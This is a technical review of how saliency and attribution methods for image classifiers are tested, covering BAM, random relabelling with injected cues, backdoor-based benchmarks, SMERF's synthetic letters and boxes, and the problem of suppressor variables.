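BAM gives more favourable results for some methods than the watermark study does, but the two studies are compatible. The networks in BAM differed completely in whether they needed the dog, whereas the first group in the watermark study could still recognise most cats and dogs without the watermark. Clark and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM or TCAV, which had the highest model contrast in BAM. They did test Integrated Gradients, which did poorly in both studies.

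### People asked to approve a network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. The study used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten dog breeds. For the cued version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 97% result on empty backgrounds came from the separate network in the bird and dog experiment, so it does not establish how much the ResNet-50 relied on backgrounds.

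Participants saw four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

| Kind of map | Trained on ordinary pictures: median (mean) | Trained with the background cue: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
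| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps made people more suspicious of the cued network, although some participants still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for both networks, and the mean was slightly higher for the cued one. For all three methods, most participants said the cued network's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected.

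The study included three other cases: a network trained on random labels, a network whose last layer had been reset, and a sound network tested on breeds it had never seen. All three made visibly wrong predictions, and participants rejected them much more firmly than the cued network, usually citing the wrong predictions and seldom the maps. The cued network's predictions showed little sign of its fault because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures.

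Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on predictions because they know what dog breeds look like. Someone without medical training could not do this with X-rays. Every participant saw maps as well as predictions, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the cued network from its predictions alone. The same group added a predictions-only condition in its 2022 study of hidden cues.

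In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues tried two other kinds of explanation on the background cue. TCAV looked promising because it ranked the background concept highly. Ranking training images by influence also seemed to work. For 50 test pictures, an average of 91% of the 86 most influential training pictures had the cue. However, in a dataset where background and class always go together, a method that favours pictures of the same class would also favour pictures with the same background. The paper calls for much more testing before anyone relies on either method.

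### A sufficient cue need not be the only one

The mask test relies on the 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds, but Zhou and colleagues found that this accuracy does not support the test. They trained a network on the same bird and dog data and tested it on animals alone, backgrounds alone and both together. It achieved high accuracy in all three cases, so either the animal or the background was enough for the network to succeed.

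A network that uses only the background and a network that outputs "bird" when an image contains either sky or a bird would both pass the test on empty backgrounds. A correct map of the first would mark only the sky. A correct map of the second might also mark the bird, which would lower its score under the strict mask. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that either the explanation method or the mask was wrong.

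Pictures in which the two features disagree, such as a bird on bamboo, would show which feature decides the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses such pictures from Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, to investigate what makes a background easier for a network to use than the bird, for example by turning the background grey. Adebayo and colleagues moved to a similar check in 2022. They added the cue to pictures that the network had placed in another class and counted how often its answer changed to the class associated with the cue.

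Zhou and colleagues also point out in an appendix that the background around a cut-out dog has a dog-shaped hole. A map that marks everything except the dog also traces its outline, so the map cannot prove that the network did not use the dog. A network can also use the absence of a feature. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may classify a picture as negative because the top is empty. A faithful map would then mark the empty top, but a test that accepts only marks on the visible watermark would wrongly reject the map. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere that a cue could have appeared in any class.

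They apply parts of this criticism to BAM. When dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a scene network can still identify the forest from the bamboo without using the dog. They add that removing an object produces a kind of picture that was not in the training data, so a loss of accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than reliance on the object.

The first point does not affect BAM's main comparison. The object network and the scene network each had only one informative feature, so neither could rely on a second cue, and both stayed accurate on the altered pictures. The contrast between them remains good evidence that some methods respond to what a network has learned, and that Guided Backpropagation hardly does. The results for the ten scene networks are weaker evidence. The first of these networks still recognised 78% of bamboo forests without the dog, so it could often classify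 them from the scenery alone. Its other nine scene classes had no added objects, so pictures without a dog were probably not unusual for it in general, but it had never been trained on a bamboo forest without one.

The objection weakens the bird and dog mask test more. The network could use the background, and the maps gave the background some importance, but neither fact shows how accurate the maps were. The objection matters less for the user study, because a buyer would want to know about a background cue even if the network also looked at the dog. The study's main result is that people were much better at noticing wrong predictions than at acting on an odd map.

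### Later use and repair

BAM's pictures have changed little, and PyPI's *BAM* page lists only one release of the software, version 0.1. Later papers disagree about what the pictures can prove. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) uses them as an absolute test, in which a map must highlight the object if the network learned objects and the scene if it learned scenes. *XAI-Units* (2025), a newer collection of tests, lists BAM as having no ground truth. Yang and Kim's own claim falls between these, since they know which of two networks should give the dog more importance but not what either map should look like.

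Newer designs try to provide the missing ground truth about what a network uses. Domeniconi and colleagues place filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. As with BAM's object network, the background does not predict the class, so they assume a trained network uses the shape. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

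Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that even this assumption can fail, because a network may recognise a square by its corners alone. In their example, the objects at the centre and edge of a picture were both meant to matter, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures using only the objects at the edge. They also criticise the remedy of Zhou and colleagues, who relabel pictures at random so that only the injected cue predicts the label. Relabelling ensures that an accurate network uses something in the cue region, but not that it uses all of it.

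Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. One of their networks counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally by design. Integrated Gradients passed their test when its path started from the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it started from black, the usual choice. Setting the weights by hand makes it certain which pixels matter, but it is less realistic, since such a network may differ from one that learned from data in ways that affect the explanation.

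## Random relabelling, which leaves the classifier only the cue

The bird and dog network could succeed by recognising either the animal or the background, so its accuracy did not show which one a correct saliency map should mark. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reassigning the labels at random, which makes the original contents of the picture useless or nearly useless for predicting them, and then adding a cue that matches the new labels. A network that still predicts well must be using the cue.

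### Flipping the labels

The experimenters start with ordinary labelled pictures in two classes. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then edit each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark if the label is 1 and leaving the picture unchanged if it is 0.

Suppose there are 100 pictures of common terns labelled 0 and 100 of Forster's terns labelled 1, and r is 0.8. On average, 20 labels of each species flip. The pictures with the new label 1 are 80 Forster's terns and 20 common terns, and all 100 receive a watermark. A network that recognises the species perfectly but ignores the watermark matches the new labels on 160 of the 200 pictures, while one that uses only the watermark matches them on all 200.

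No cleverer use of the birds can beat 80% on average, because nothing in the picture shows whether its label flipped. For a picture with original label y, the answer y is right with probability r and the other answer with probability 1 − r. The best a network can do without the cue is to choose the likelier answer every time, so

expected accuracy without the cue ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 both labels are equally likely, so the birds give no information about which is correct. A network may memorise the flipped labels of its training pictures, but this does not help it on the test pictures, because their labels flip independently. With more than two classes, the experimenters set a probability for each pair of old and new labels, and the largest of these is the limit on accuracy without the cue.

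A network that ignores the cue could still exceed the limit by luck on a small test set. The test sets in this study had 200 pictures, so 95% accuracy means at least 190 correct answers. At r = 0.5, the probability of this is

Σ C(200, k) / 2²⁰⁰ for k from 190 to 200 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

The same calculation for larger values of r shows how the guarantee weakens. It assumes a network that recognises the species perfectly and ignores the cue.

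| r | Expected accuracy without the cue, at most | Chance of at least 190 out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.008 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 |

At r = 0.5, high test accuracy therefore replaces the usual check of adding or removing the cue. At r = 1 the labels are the original ones, so accuracy does not show whether the classifier uses the cue.

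### Every place where the cue could appear

Because a network can also use the absence of a cue, Zhou and colleagues score each map against a joint region, which is the union of the cue regions of all the changes used across the classes. The cue region of a change m is the set of pixels where the changed picture q(m, x) differs from the original picture x.

For example, suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, each covering 10% of the picture. For a picture with the bottom watermark, a map places 50% of its attribution where the top watermark would be and 40% on the bottom one. The map scores 40% against the visible watermark alone and 90% against the joint region, which covers 20% of the picture.

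When only one class has the cue, the joint region is the same as the cue region, and it also applies to images without the cue. The experimenters can score a cued model on these clean images because they know where the watermark would have been. On a clean image, a correct map might highlight an ordinary patch of sky, which would be of little use to an engineer who does not suspect a watermark.

The joint region is also informative only if the cue has a limited number of possible positions. As Clark and colleagues note, when a watermark can appear anywhere, the evidence of its absence is spread over the whole image. The joint region would then cover almost all of the image, and any map would score close to 100%.

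### Similar birds and five kinds of cue

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a classifier whose accuracy on a hard task seems superhuman until someone finds that it depends on an artefact. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on a public collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most. They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each of the eight species from Flickr and set aside 100 per species for testing. The task is hard without a cue. A ResNet-34 trained on the new photographs recognised 40 of the 100 test photographs of fish crows and mistook 37 for common ravens.

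The main experiment used 100 networks, each trained from random starting weights to distinguish one pair of similar species, with r = 0.5 and one of five cues on the positive class: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. The saliency test included only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy on the test pictures. The methods tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and the score was the share of attribution inside the joint region.

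This share should be close to 100% for every network, whatever the size of the region. None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would score 40%. Pixels inside the region received on average about 3.3 times as much attribution as those outside. SHAP's score also depended heavily on the kind of cue, which an engineer with ordinary data would not know in advance.

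The January 2022 MIT News article *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that most methods barely reached a random baseline of 50%. In the study itself, the baseline varies, because a random map's share equals the fraction of the picture that the joint region covers. A score of 50% would be poor for a region that fills half the picture and good for one that fills a tenth.

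A saliency method might score badly because the test is impossible to pass, but a similar experiment with text makes this less likely. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Some of their models first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. Attention weights, which many researchers read as importance scores, did much worse, with an average of 10.3% of the weight on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. When the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label, the word-selecting models sometimes selected those instead.

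### Present and absent watermarks

The saliency maps were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network outputs "negative" by default unless it detects the watermark. Methods that hide parts of the picture, such as LIME, also cannot easily add a missing watermark, though they can cover an existing one. Maps may therefore mislead people most about negative predictions.

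The watermark study by Clark and colleagues suggests another explanation: the maps simply respond to conspicuous marks. Pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about average attribution when it was absent. This was true even of the cued networks, even though the absence of a watermark was also informative for them. Attribution to the watermark was higher still in networks trained on images without watermarks.

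A random map is therefore too easy a baseline. The watermark covered about 12% of the picture, so at twice the average attribution it receives about 24% of the total, even with a clean network. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their cued networks with clean ones on the same pictures, so some of SHAP's lead over a random map may come from the cues being conspicuous. It is hard to say how much, because Clark and colleagues used a small network and tested Gradient SHAP, a variant that estimates SHAP values from gradients.

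In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP now assigned the bright watermark less attribution than the same area without a watermark. An explanation of what the network learned should not depend so much on which end of the scale counts as zero.

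### Training progress and visibility

Zhou and colleagues also scored the maps at intermediate stages of training. As a network's accuracy on relabelled pictures rises, it must be relying more on the cue, so the share of attribution in the joint region should also rise. This rise was clearest for SHAP with watermarks. For the other methods and cues, the trend was weak or noisy, so an engineer could not have used those maps to tell a network that was just beginning to use the cue from one that depended on it.

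*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation. The experimenters trained classifiers to tell zebras from horses, with watermarks on different proportions of the training images, and ranked the watermark among 12 image segments by attribution. Once the proportion passed 25%, the watermark's average rank changed only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the upper end, the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every other picture as a horse. The paper presents the watermark's high rank, even when the network relied on it little, as an advantage because it could give an early warning. However, the rank is a poor measure of how serious the problem is, and a conspicuous watermark might rank highly in a clean network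 too.

For the visibility test, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks, 20 for each kind of cue. They varied how visible the cue was while keeping its region the same, for example by changing the watermark's font size. The cue's share of attribution rose consistently with visibility only when SHAP was applied to watermarks. SHAP's sensitivity to visibility is a weakness in practice, because people can often find an obvious watermark without help and need explanations most for faint ones.

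Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also found that more visible cues were not easier for saliency methods to locate. They suggest that a network learns a clear cue so easily that its weights need little fine adjustment, which may leave less for a map to detect. This result counts somewhat against the idea that maps mainly highlight conspicuous marks. However, every network in this experiment had learned the cue, and "visibility" referred to the cue's opacity. Clark and colleagues compared pictures with and without a watermark, which is a much larger difference than a change in opacity.

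### When the birds still help: the Shapley bound

When r is above 0.5, the birds also help predict the label, so some attribution outside the joint region may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much using the Shapley value, the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. They divide the network's accuracy between the joint region, M, and the rest of the picture, O. Each part's share is the average of the accuracy it adds when included first and when included second.

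Let a(M) be the expected accuracy with only the joint region available, a(O) with only the rest, a(M, O) with both and a(∅) with neither. The credits are

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(M)]

With neither part available, the network guesses, so a(∅) = 0.5. The derivation assumes that the cue alone is enough for the network's full accuracy p, so a(M) = a(M, O) = p. For r of at least 0.5, the accuracy limit gives a(O) ≤ r. Therefore

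v(M) = ½ [2p − 0.5 − a(O)] ≥ ½ (2p − r − 0.5)

The two credits add up to p − 0.5. Dividing by this total gives the cue's share:

share of the cue ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For p = 1 and r = 0.8, this is (2 − 0.8 − 0.5) / (2 − 1) = 0.7, so the cue should receive at least 70% of the attribution. If the two species look so alike that the network cannot use the birds, a(O) is 0.5 and the cue's share is 100%. At an accuracy of 95% instead of 100%, the lower limit falls to about 67%.

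Zhou and colleagues tested six values of r from 0.5 to 1.0. For each value and each kind of cue, they trained four networks, two on similar species and two on species that look different, such as the common tern and the fish crow. All 120 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as the theory allows. The plain gradient followed the predicted range only on pictures that contained the watermark. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Results also did not differ clearly between similar and distinct species, although the differences between distinct species should be easier for a network to use.

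A map outside the range does not prove that SHAP's calculation was wrong. The bound divides a network's accuracy over a whole dataset between two regions, while SHAP divides the output for one picture among many patches. The Shapley value may also be the wrong standard for reliance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Such a method can give a feature a score of zero even when changing it would change the output. Two models with the same attribution can respond to changes in completely different ways.

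The bound has a further problem with perfectly accurate networks. At r = 0.8, each species appears both with and without the watermark, and the label always agrees with the watermark. A perfect network must therefore follow the watermark on every picture, and adding or removing it would always change the answer. The network relies completely on the cue by that standard, yet a map that gives the cue only 70% would satisfy the bound. The lower figure comes from assuming that the cue is unavailable, but the watermark is always either present or absent in the data.

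At r = 1 the bound can instead be too strict. If a network recognised the birds perfectly and ignored the watermark, a correct map would give the watermark no credit. The bound would still require at least 50%, because it assumes the network can predict the label from the cue alone. The results at r = 0.5 are easier to interpret because they do not depend on how to divide credit between two useful features.

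### Does a correct map put everything on the cue?

Even at r = 0.5, a perfect map might mark some pixels outside the joint region. Those pixels do not predict the label by themselves, but they can help a network read the cue. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, because a model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from an informative feature. For example, a patch of sky brightened by an experimenter may look like sky on a sunny day, but comparing it with the sky around it would reveal the difference. If a network makes this comparison, a map that marks the surrounding sky is faithful because the network uses those pixels.

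This objection applies most clearly to changes in brightness, hue and blur. It is weaker for a watermark with recognisable letters, which a network can identify without the rest of the picture. Low scores are therefore less conclusive for brightness, hue and blur, and a map with a share of 80% for a brightness cue is not necessarily wrong. A share close to that of a random map still counts against the map, unless the network really uses the surroundings as much as the cue.

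Zhou and colleagues argue that a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen pictures, should lose its attribution as the network becomes more accurate. Suppressors also complicate this requirement for false alarms. In the watermark study, the maps still highlighted a watermark that did not predict the label. Clark and colleagues point out that a network could subtract such a watermark to recover the animal underneath, in which case the attribution would be correct but an engineer would have nothing to fix. They doubt that this was the main cause, because the clean networks' maps highlighted the watermark too.

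Zhang and colleagues object that a network may use only part of the cue. This matters less here because the score is the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the joint region, a kind of score they call precision. If a network recognises a watermark from a single letter, a map that marks only that letter still scores 100%. The same map would score lower on recall, which measures how much of the known region the map covers, and on intersection over union, because it leaves out the other letters.

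The share of attribution is a weak test when the region is large. If a blur covers 90% of the picture, a random map scores 90%, so a method can beat it by at most ten points. Plotting the share against the size of the region, as Zhou and colleagues do, shows this but does not make the score more sensitive. Smaller cues help, as do the small shapes used by Domeniconi and colleagues. Relabelling is unnecessary for those images because their backgrounds are uninformative.

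### Keeping an ordinary task

At r = 0.5, the birds' features no longer help predict the label, so the network learns to detect watermarks or blur instead of classifying birds. Real networks usually combine a cue with legitimate features, and a method that finds a cue when it is the only useful feature may miss it when there are others. Raising r makes the birds' features useful again but also makes it uncertain which features the network uses. Later tests address this by using synthetic images with rules that combine several cues.

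Yang and colleagues keep the ordinary task by using a backdoor, a technique from computer security. They add a trigger pattern to some training pictures and relabel those pictures as one chosen class. The network still recognises ordinary pictures, but when the trigger is present it gives the chosen class in up to 100% of cases. As with random relabelling, the original contents of the altered pictures cannot explain the new label, but the other pictures keep their correct labels.

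To score a map, the researchers replace its highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the picture without the trigger. If the map has found the trigger, the network should return to the original class. With a visible trigger, the pixels outside it are identical in both versions, so marking them doesn't improve a map's score. Both versions resemble the training data, so the network is less likely to react to the repaired picture as an unfamiliar input. The researchers also measure trigger recall, the fraction of the trigger's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring ones. This measure is too strict if the network uses only part of the trigger.

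Yang and colleagues tested nine saliency methods on ResNet-18 networks with three image datasets. Gradient methods and relatives of Integrated Gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM. This reverses the ranking in BAM, where Grad-CAM was among the best and Integrated Gradients did poorly. A likely reason is that the pasted objects in BAM were large enough for Grad-CAM's coarse grid, whereas a trigger can be a fine pattern. They left out LIME and SHAP, partly because they require a lot of computation, so the results don't show whether SHAP would have kept its lead.

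Technical settings also changed the results. The gradient methods located triggers better when the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution scores. Grad-CAM did better when it explained the network's final probabilities, while methods related to Integrated Gradients did better with the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. A poor result may therefore reflect a poor choice of settings as well as a weakness in the method.

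### A trial run on a known cue

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try an explanation method on networks that rely on a known cue before applying it to the network they care about. For an X-ray classifier, they could randomly relabel a copy of the images, add a timestamp to one class and train a network on the result. If the method does not highlight the timestamp on this network, developers have little reason to trust a map of the real one that shows no such cue.

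Passing the trial is weaker evidence, because SHAP's results with watermarks did not carry over to the other cues. Developers would need to try several kinds of cue, including faint ones and ones that cover larger areas. Even then, the real data may contain a cue they did not think of. Serena Booth, who worked on the relabelling study, gave MIT News the example of image resolution, which people may not notice but a network can use.

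The trial network should also resemble the real one. The relabelling results come from ResNet-34, which applies small filters across the picture, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 saliency methods on eight networks of both kinds, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. However, it has no injected cue, and its localisation test scores the maps against outlines of the objects, so its results don't establish whether SHAP's lead would hold on transformers.

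The trial should also include a network that does not rely on the timestamp, to catch false alarms. Developers could train it on the original labels with the timestamp on half the images in each class, check that removing the timestamp does not change its predictions, and compare its maps with the other network's maps on the same X-rays.

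## Synthetic images with a known labelling rule

A real classifier may use one feature only when another is present. Random relabelling with a single cue does not reproduce this behaviour, and such combinations are hard to control in photographs. With synthetic images, researchers can choose a labelling rule that involves several objects, train a network on images labelled by that rule and check that the network follows it.

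### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues built SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), which tests explanation methods on synthetic images with known labelling rules. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. Each image can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter. It may also contain a large box (10 by 10 pixels), a small box (4 by 4 pixels), or both. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and seven rules assign labels to them.

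| Objects that matter | A picture is positive if |
|---|---|
| Large box | it has the large box |
| Letter | the letter is B |
| Both boxes | it has both boxes |
| All three, depending on the small box | with a small box: it also has the large box; without: the letter is B |
| All three, depending on the large box | with a large box: it also has the small box; without: the letter is B |
| All three, depending on the small box | with a small box: the letter is B; without: it has the large box |
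| All three, depending on the large box | with a large box: the letter is B; without: it has the small box |

The last four rules imitate a classifier that relies on the glove when the picture contains a hitter and on the bat otherwise. Kim and colleagues leave out combinations that a rule does not cover, such as pictures without a letter under the letter rule.

### The rule "positive only if both boxes are present"

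Under this rule, the three combinations that contain both boxes (with no letter, an A or a B) are positive, and the other nine are negative. Kim and colleagues generated 6,000 training pictures for each positive combination and 2,000 for each negative one, so each label had 18,000 pictures.

They then tested the network on new pictures of each combination. It classified every picture correctly in ten combinations. In the other two, which had both boxes and a letter, it scored 96.8% with an A and 97.6% with a B. Comparing combinations that differ in one object shows what the output depends on. If a picture has the large box and a B, adding the small box changes the answer to positive. Replacing the B with an A or removing the B does not. A network that relied on the letter or on a single box would have failed on at least one combination. Across all seven rules, the lowest accuracy on any combination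 was 90%.

| Picture | The map should mark | The map should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes and a letter | Both boxes | The letter |
| Both boxes, no letter | Both boxes | No object |
| One box or none, with a letter | No particular object | The letter |
| One box or none, no letter | No particular object | No object |

The negative pictures contain nothing for a map to mark, because the answer depends on a missing box that could have been anywhere. Kim and colleagues do not score maps on these pictures for correct marking.

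The check shows which objects matter, but not which of their pixels matter. A network that uses only the corners of a box, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would therefore also pass.

### Scores with one relevant object and with several

To compute intersection over union (IoU), Kim and colleagues blur the map and keep the highest-valued pixels, as many as the relevant objects contain. The two boxes contain 100 and 16 pixels, so they keep 116. Suppose these cover the whole large box and 16 pixels of the letter, but none of the small box. The IoU is then 100/132, or about 0.76, so the map passes the threshold of 0.5 even though it leaves out half of the rule.

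The test included ten leading saliency methods, or fifteen counting variants. When the label depended on one object, most methods had an average IoU above 0.5. When several objects interacted, every method's average fell below 0.5, and each method's worst combination was also worse than in the single-object case.

Kim and colleagues also measured the share of attribution on the relevant objects, because IoU discards the pixel scores. In their example, a map gives each pixel of the right object 1 and each pixel of a wrong object 0.8. The IoU is 1 for the right object and 0 for the wrong one, so it does not show that the wrong object also scored highly. The shares are 0.75 and 0.24. The results are a little better by this measure. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference picture, narrowly exceeded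 0.5 on average under the rules with several objects. But only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation put more than half of its attribution on the right objects in every combination that also contained an irrelevant one, and it did so only under the both-boxes rule.

Some of the drop may come from target size. At 16 pixels, the small box is easy to miss, and it is sometimes the only relevant object under the conditional rules but never under the two simple ones. Size cannot explain the worst failures under the rule that uses the small box when there is a large box and the letter otherwise. For 13 of the 15 methods, the lowest share occurred on pictures with the large box and a B. A correct map of these pictures marks the large box, but most methods gave more attribution to the letter.

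Even under the simple rules, the methods assigned attribution to irrelevant objects. When the label depended only on the large box, every method gave the box a smaller share of the attribution if the picture also contained a letter. The Integrated Gradients maps highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, and in one picture the large box looked most important even for a network that used only the letter. Someone who did not know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

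The networks for the complex rules were larger, because smaller ones could not learn those rules. The difference in size does not seem to explain the drop in scores, since AlexNet and VGG16, two older and larger designs, produced the same pattern. Training networks to withstand small deliberate changes to the picture improved the gradient and SmoothGrad maps under the simple rules, but scores still fell under the complex ones.

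Finally, Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The minimum shares generally fell, and every method was far below 0.5 in its worst combination, even when only one object mattered. Kim and colleagues regard a method's performance on SMERF as a rough upper limit on how well it would do on realistic pictures.

### A pixel that helps without predicting the label

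Suppressors, such as the surroundings of a brightened patch, improve predictions without predicting anything by themselves. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a minimal case with two pixels:

pixel 1 = label + noise

pixel 2 = noise

If the label and the noise are each +1 or −1 at random, there are four equally likely pictures.

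| Picture | Label | Noise | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Pixel 1 determines the label in pictures A and D, but in B and C it is 0, which is consistent with either label. A classifier that uses only pixel 1 can therefore reach 75% accuracy on average. Using pixel 2 alone is no better than guessing. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 removes the noise and gives the right label every time.

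The best classifier thus has the weights 1 and −1, and the gradient method calls the two pixels equally important. The suppressor can even look more important. In the general case, the noise in the two pixels has strengths s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the ratio of the best weights is

|w₂ / w₁| = |c| · s₁ / s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in pixel 1 as in pixel 2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the pixel that carries the label.

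Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many explanation methods in this setting. The gradient method, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give the suppressor some importance. The few methods that give it none all use statistics of the training data. The pattern method, for example, replaces each weight with the covariance between the pixel and the classifier's output. In the four pictures, this covariance is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1 for pixel 1 and (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 for pixel 2.

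The derivation covers only linear classifiers, and real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-variable case and extends the work to more complicated models.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested whether suppressors also cause problems in larger images and non-linear networks. Their four tasks used tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels.

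- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the last task, every picture contains both shapes, and each is added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs agree.

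The backgrounds were independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or greyscale ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share noise. A network can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract that noise.

The study covered sixteen explanation methods and three kinds of model: a linear classifier, a network of fully connected layers and a convolutional network, the same type as ResNet. It used only models with at least 80% accuracy and only pictures that they classified correctly. It also included four baselines that did not use the model: two edge filters, random scores and the picture itself.

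No method was best in every case. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and the share of attribution on the shapes fell most clearly in the task with moving shapes. On smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, beat nearly all the explanation methods in the tasks with moving shapes and with two signs. Two methods related to the pattern method did well when the shapes had fixed positions but worse when the shapes moved.

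The quality of the maps also depended on the kind of model, even when accuracy was nearly the same. In the task with moving shapes on smoothed noise, the fully connected network had an accuracy of 99.5% and the convolutional network 100%, but their maps differed greatly in quality.

The edge filter could find the shapes easily in some of these images. The experimenters made the shapes stand out until the networks could learn the task, and the moving shapes had to be especially conspicuous. A smoothed background also has few edges, so the filter would respond mainly to the shape. Its high score still shows that a method can do well on these images without revealing anything about the model.

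The lower scores on smoothed noise are also hard to interpret. In three of the four tasks, the shapes were fainter against smoothed noise than against independent noise, which may account for some of the difference. More importantly, *XAI-TRIS* defines the correct pixels by how the pictures were made and does not measure which pixels each network used. If a network subtracts the background noise, a map that marks the background may be faithful to the network and still receive a lower score.

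### Whether the correct answer lies in the data or the model

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such a map should get a lower score. They want explanation methods to have the statistical association property, meaning that a method gives importance to a feature only if that feature is itself associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already used this definition in a linear test.

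Their argument is based on how people use explanations. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure rises with age. A model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who reads that age is important could wrongly conclude that it predicts the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another feature, and an auditor could mistake this for discrimination.

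Haufe and colleagues also reject the usual faithfulness test, which removes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy. If pixel 2, the suppressor, is set to zero, the model can no longer classify pictures B and C. A map that marks this pixel therefore scores well on the test.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the opposite position. They want an explanation to describe how the model reaches its output, even if the model relies on misleading correlations. They define the importance of a part of the input by removing it:

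importance of a part = output for the full input − output without the part

The method comes from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with removable beaks, wings and other parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended it to black-and-white images, tables and time series. Because the data are synthetic, removing a part leaves no hole or other artefact. The researchers found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

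By this definition, pixel 2 matters. In picture A, setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, so its importance is −1. In picture B, changing it from 1 to −1 produces picture C and reverses the classifier's answer. An engineer would want to know this if the sensor behind pixel 2 could break. Changing the noise itself, however, alters both pixels equally and leaves the output the same.

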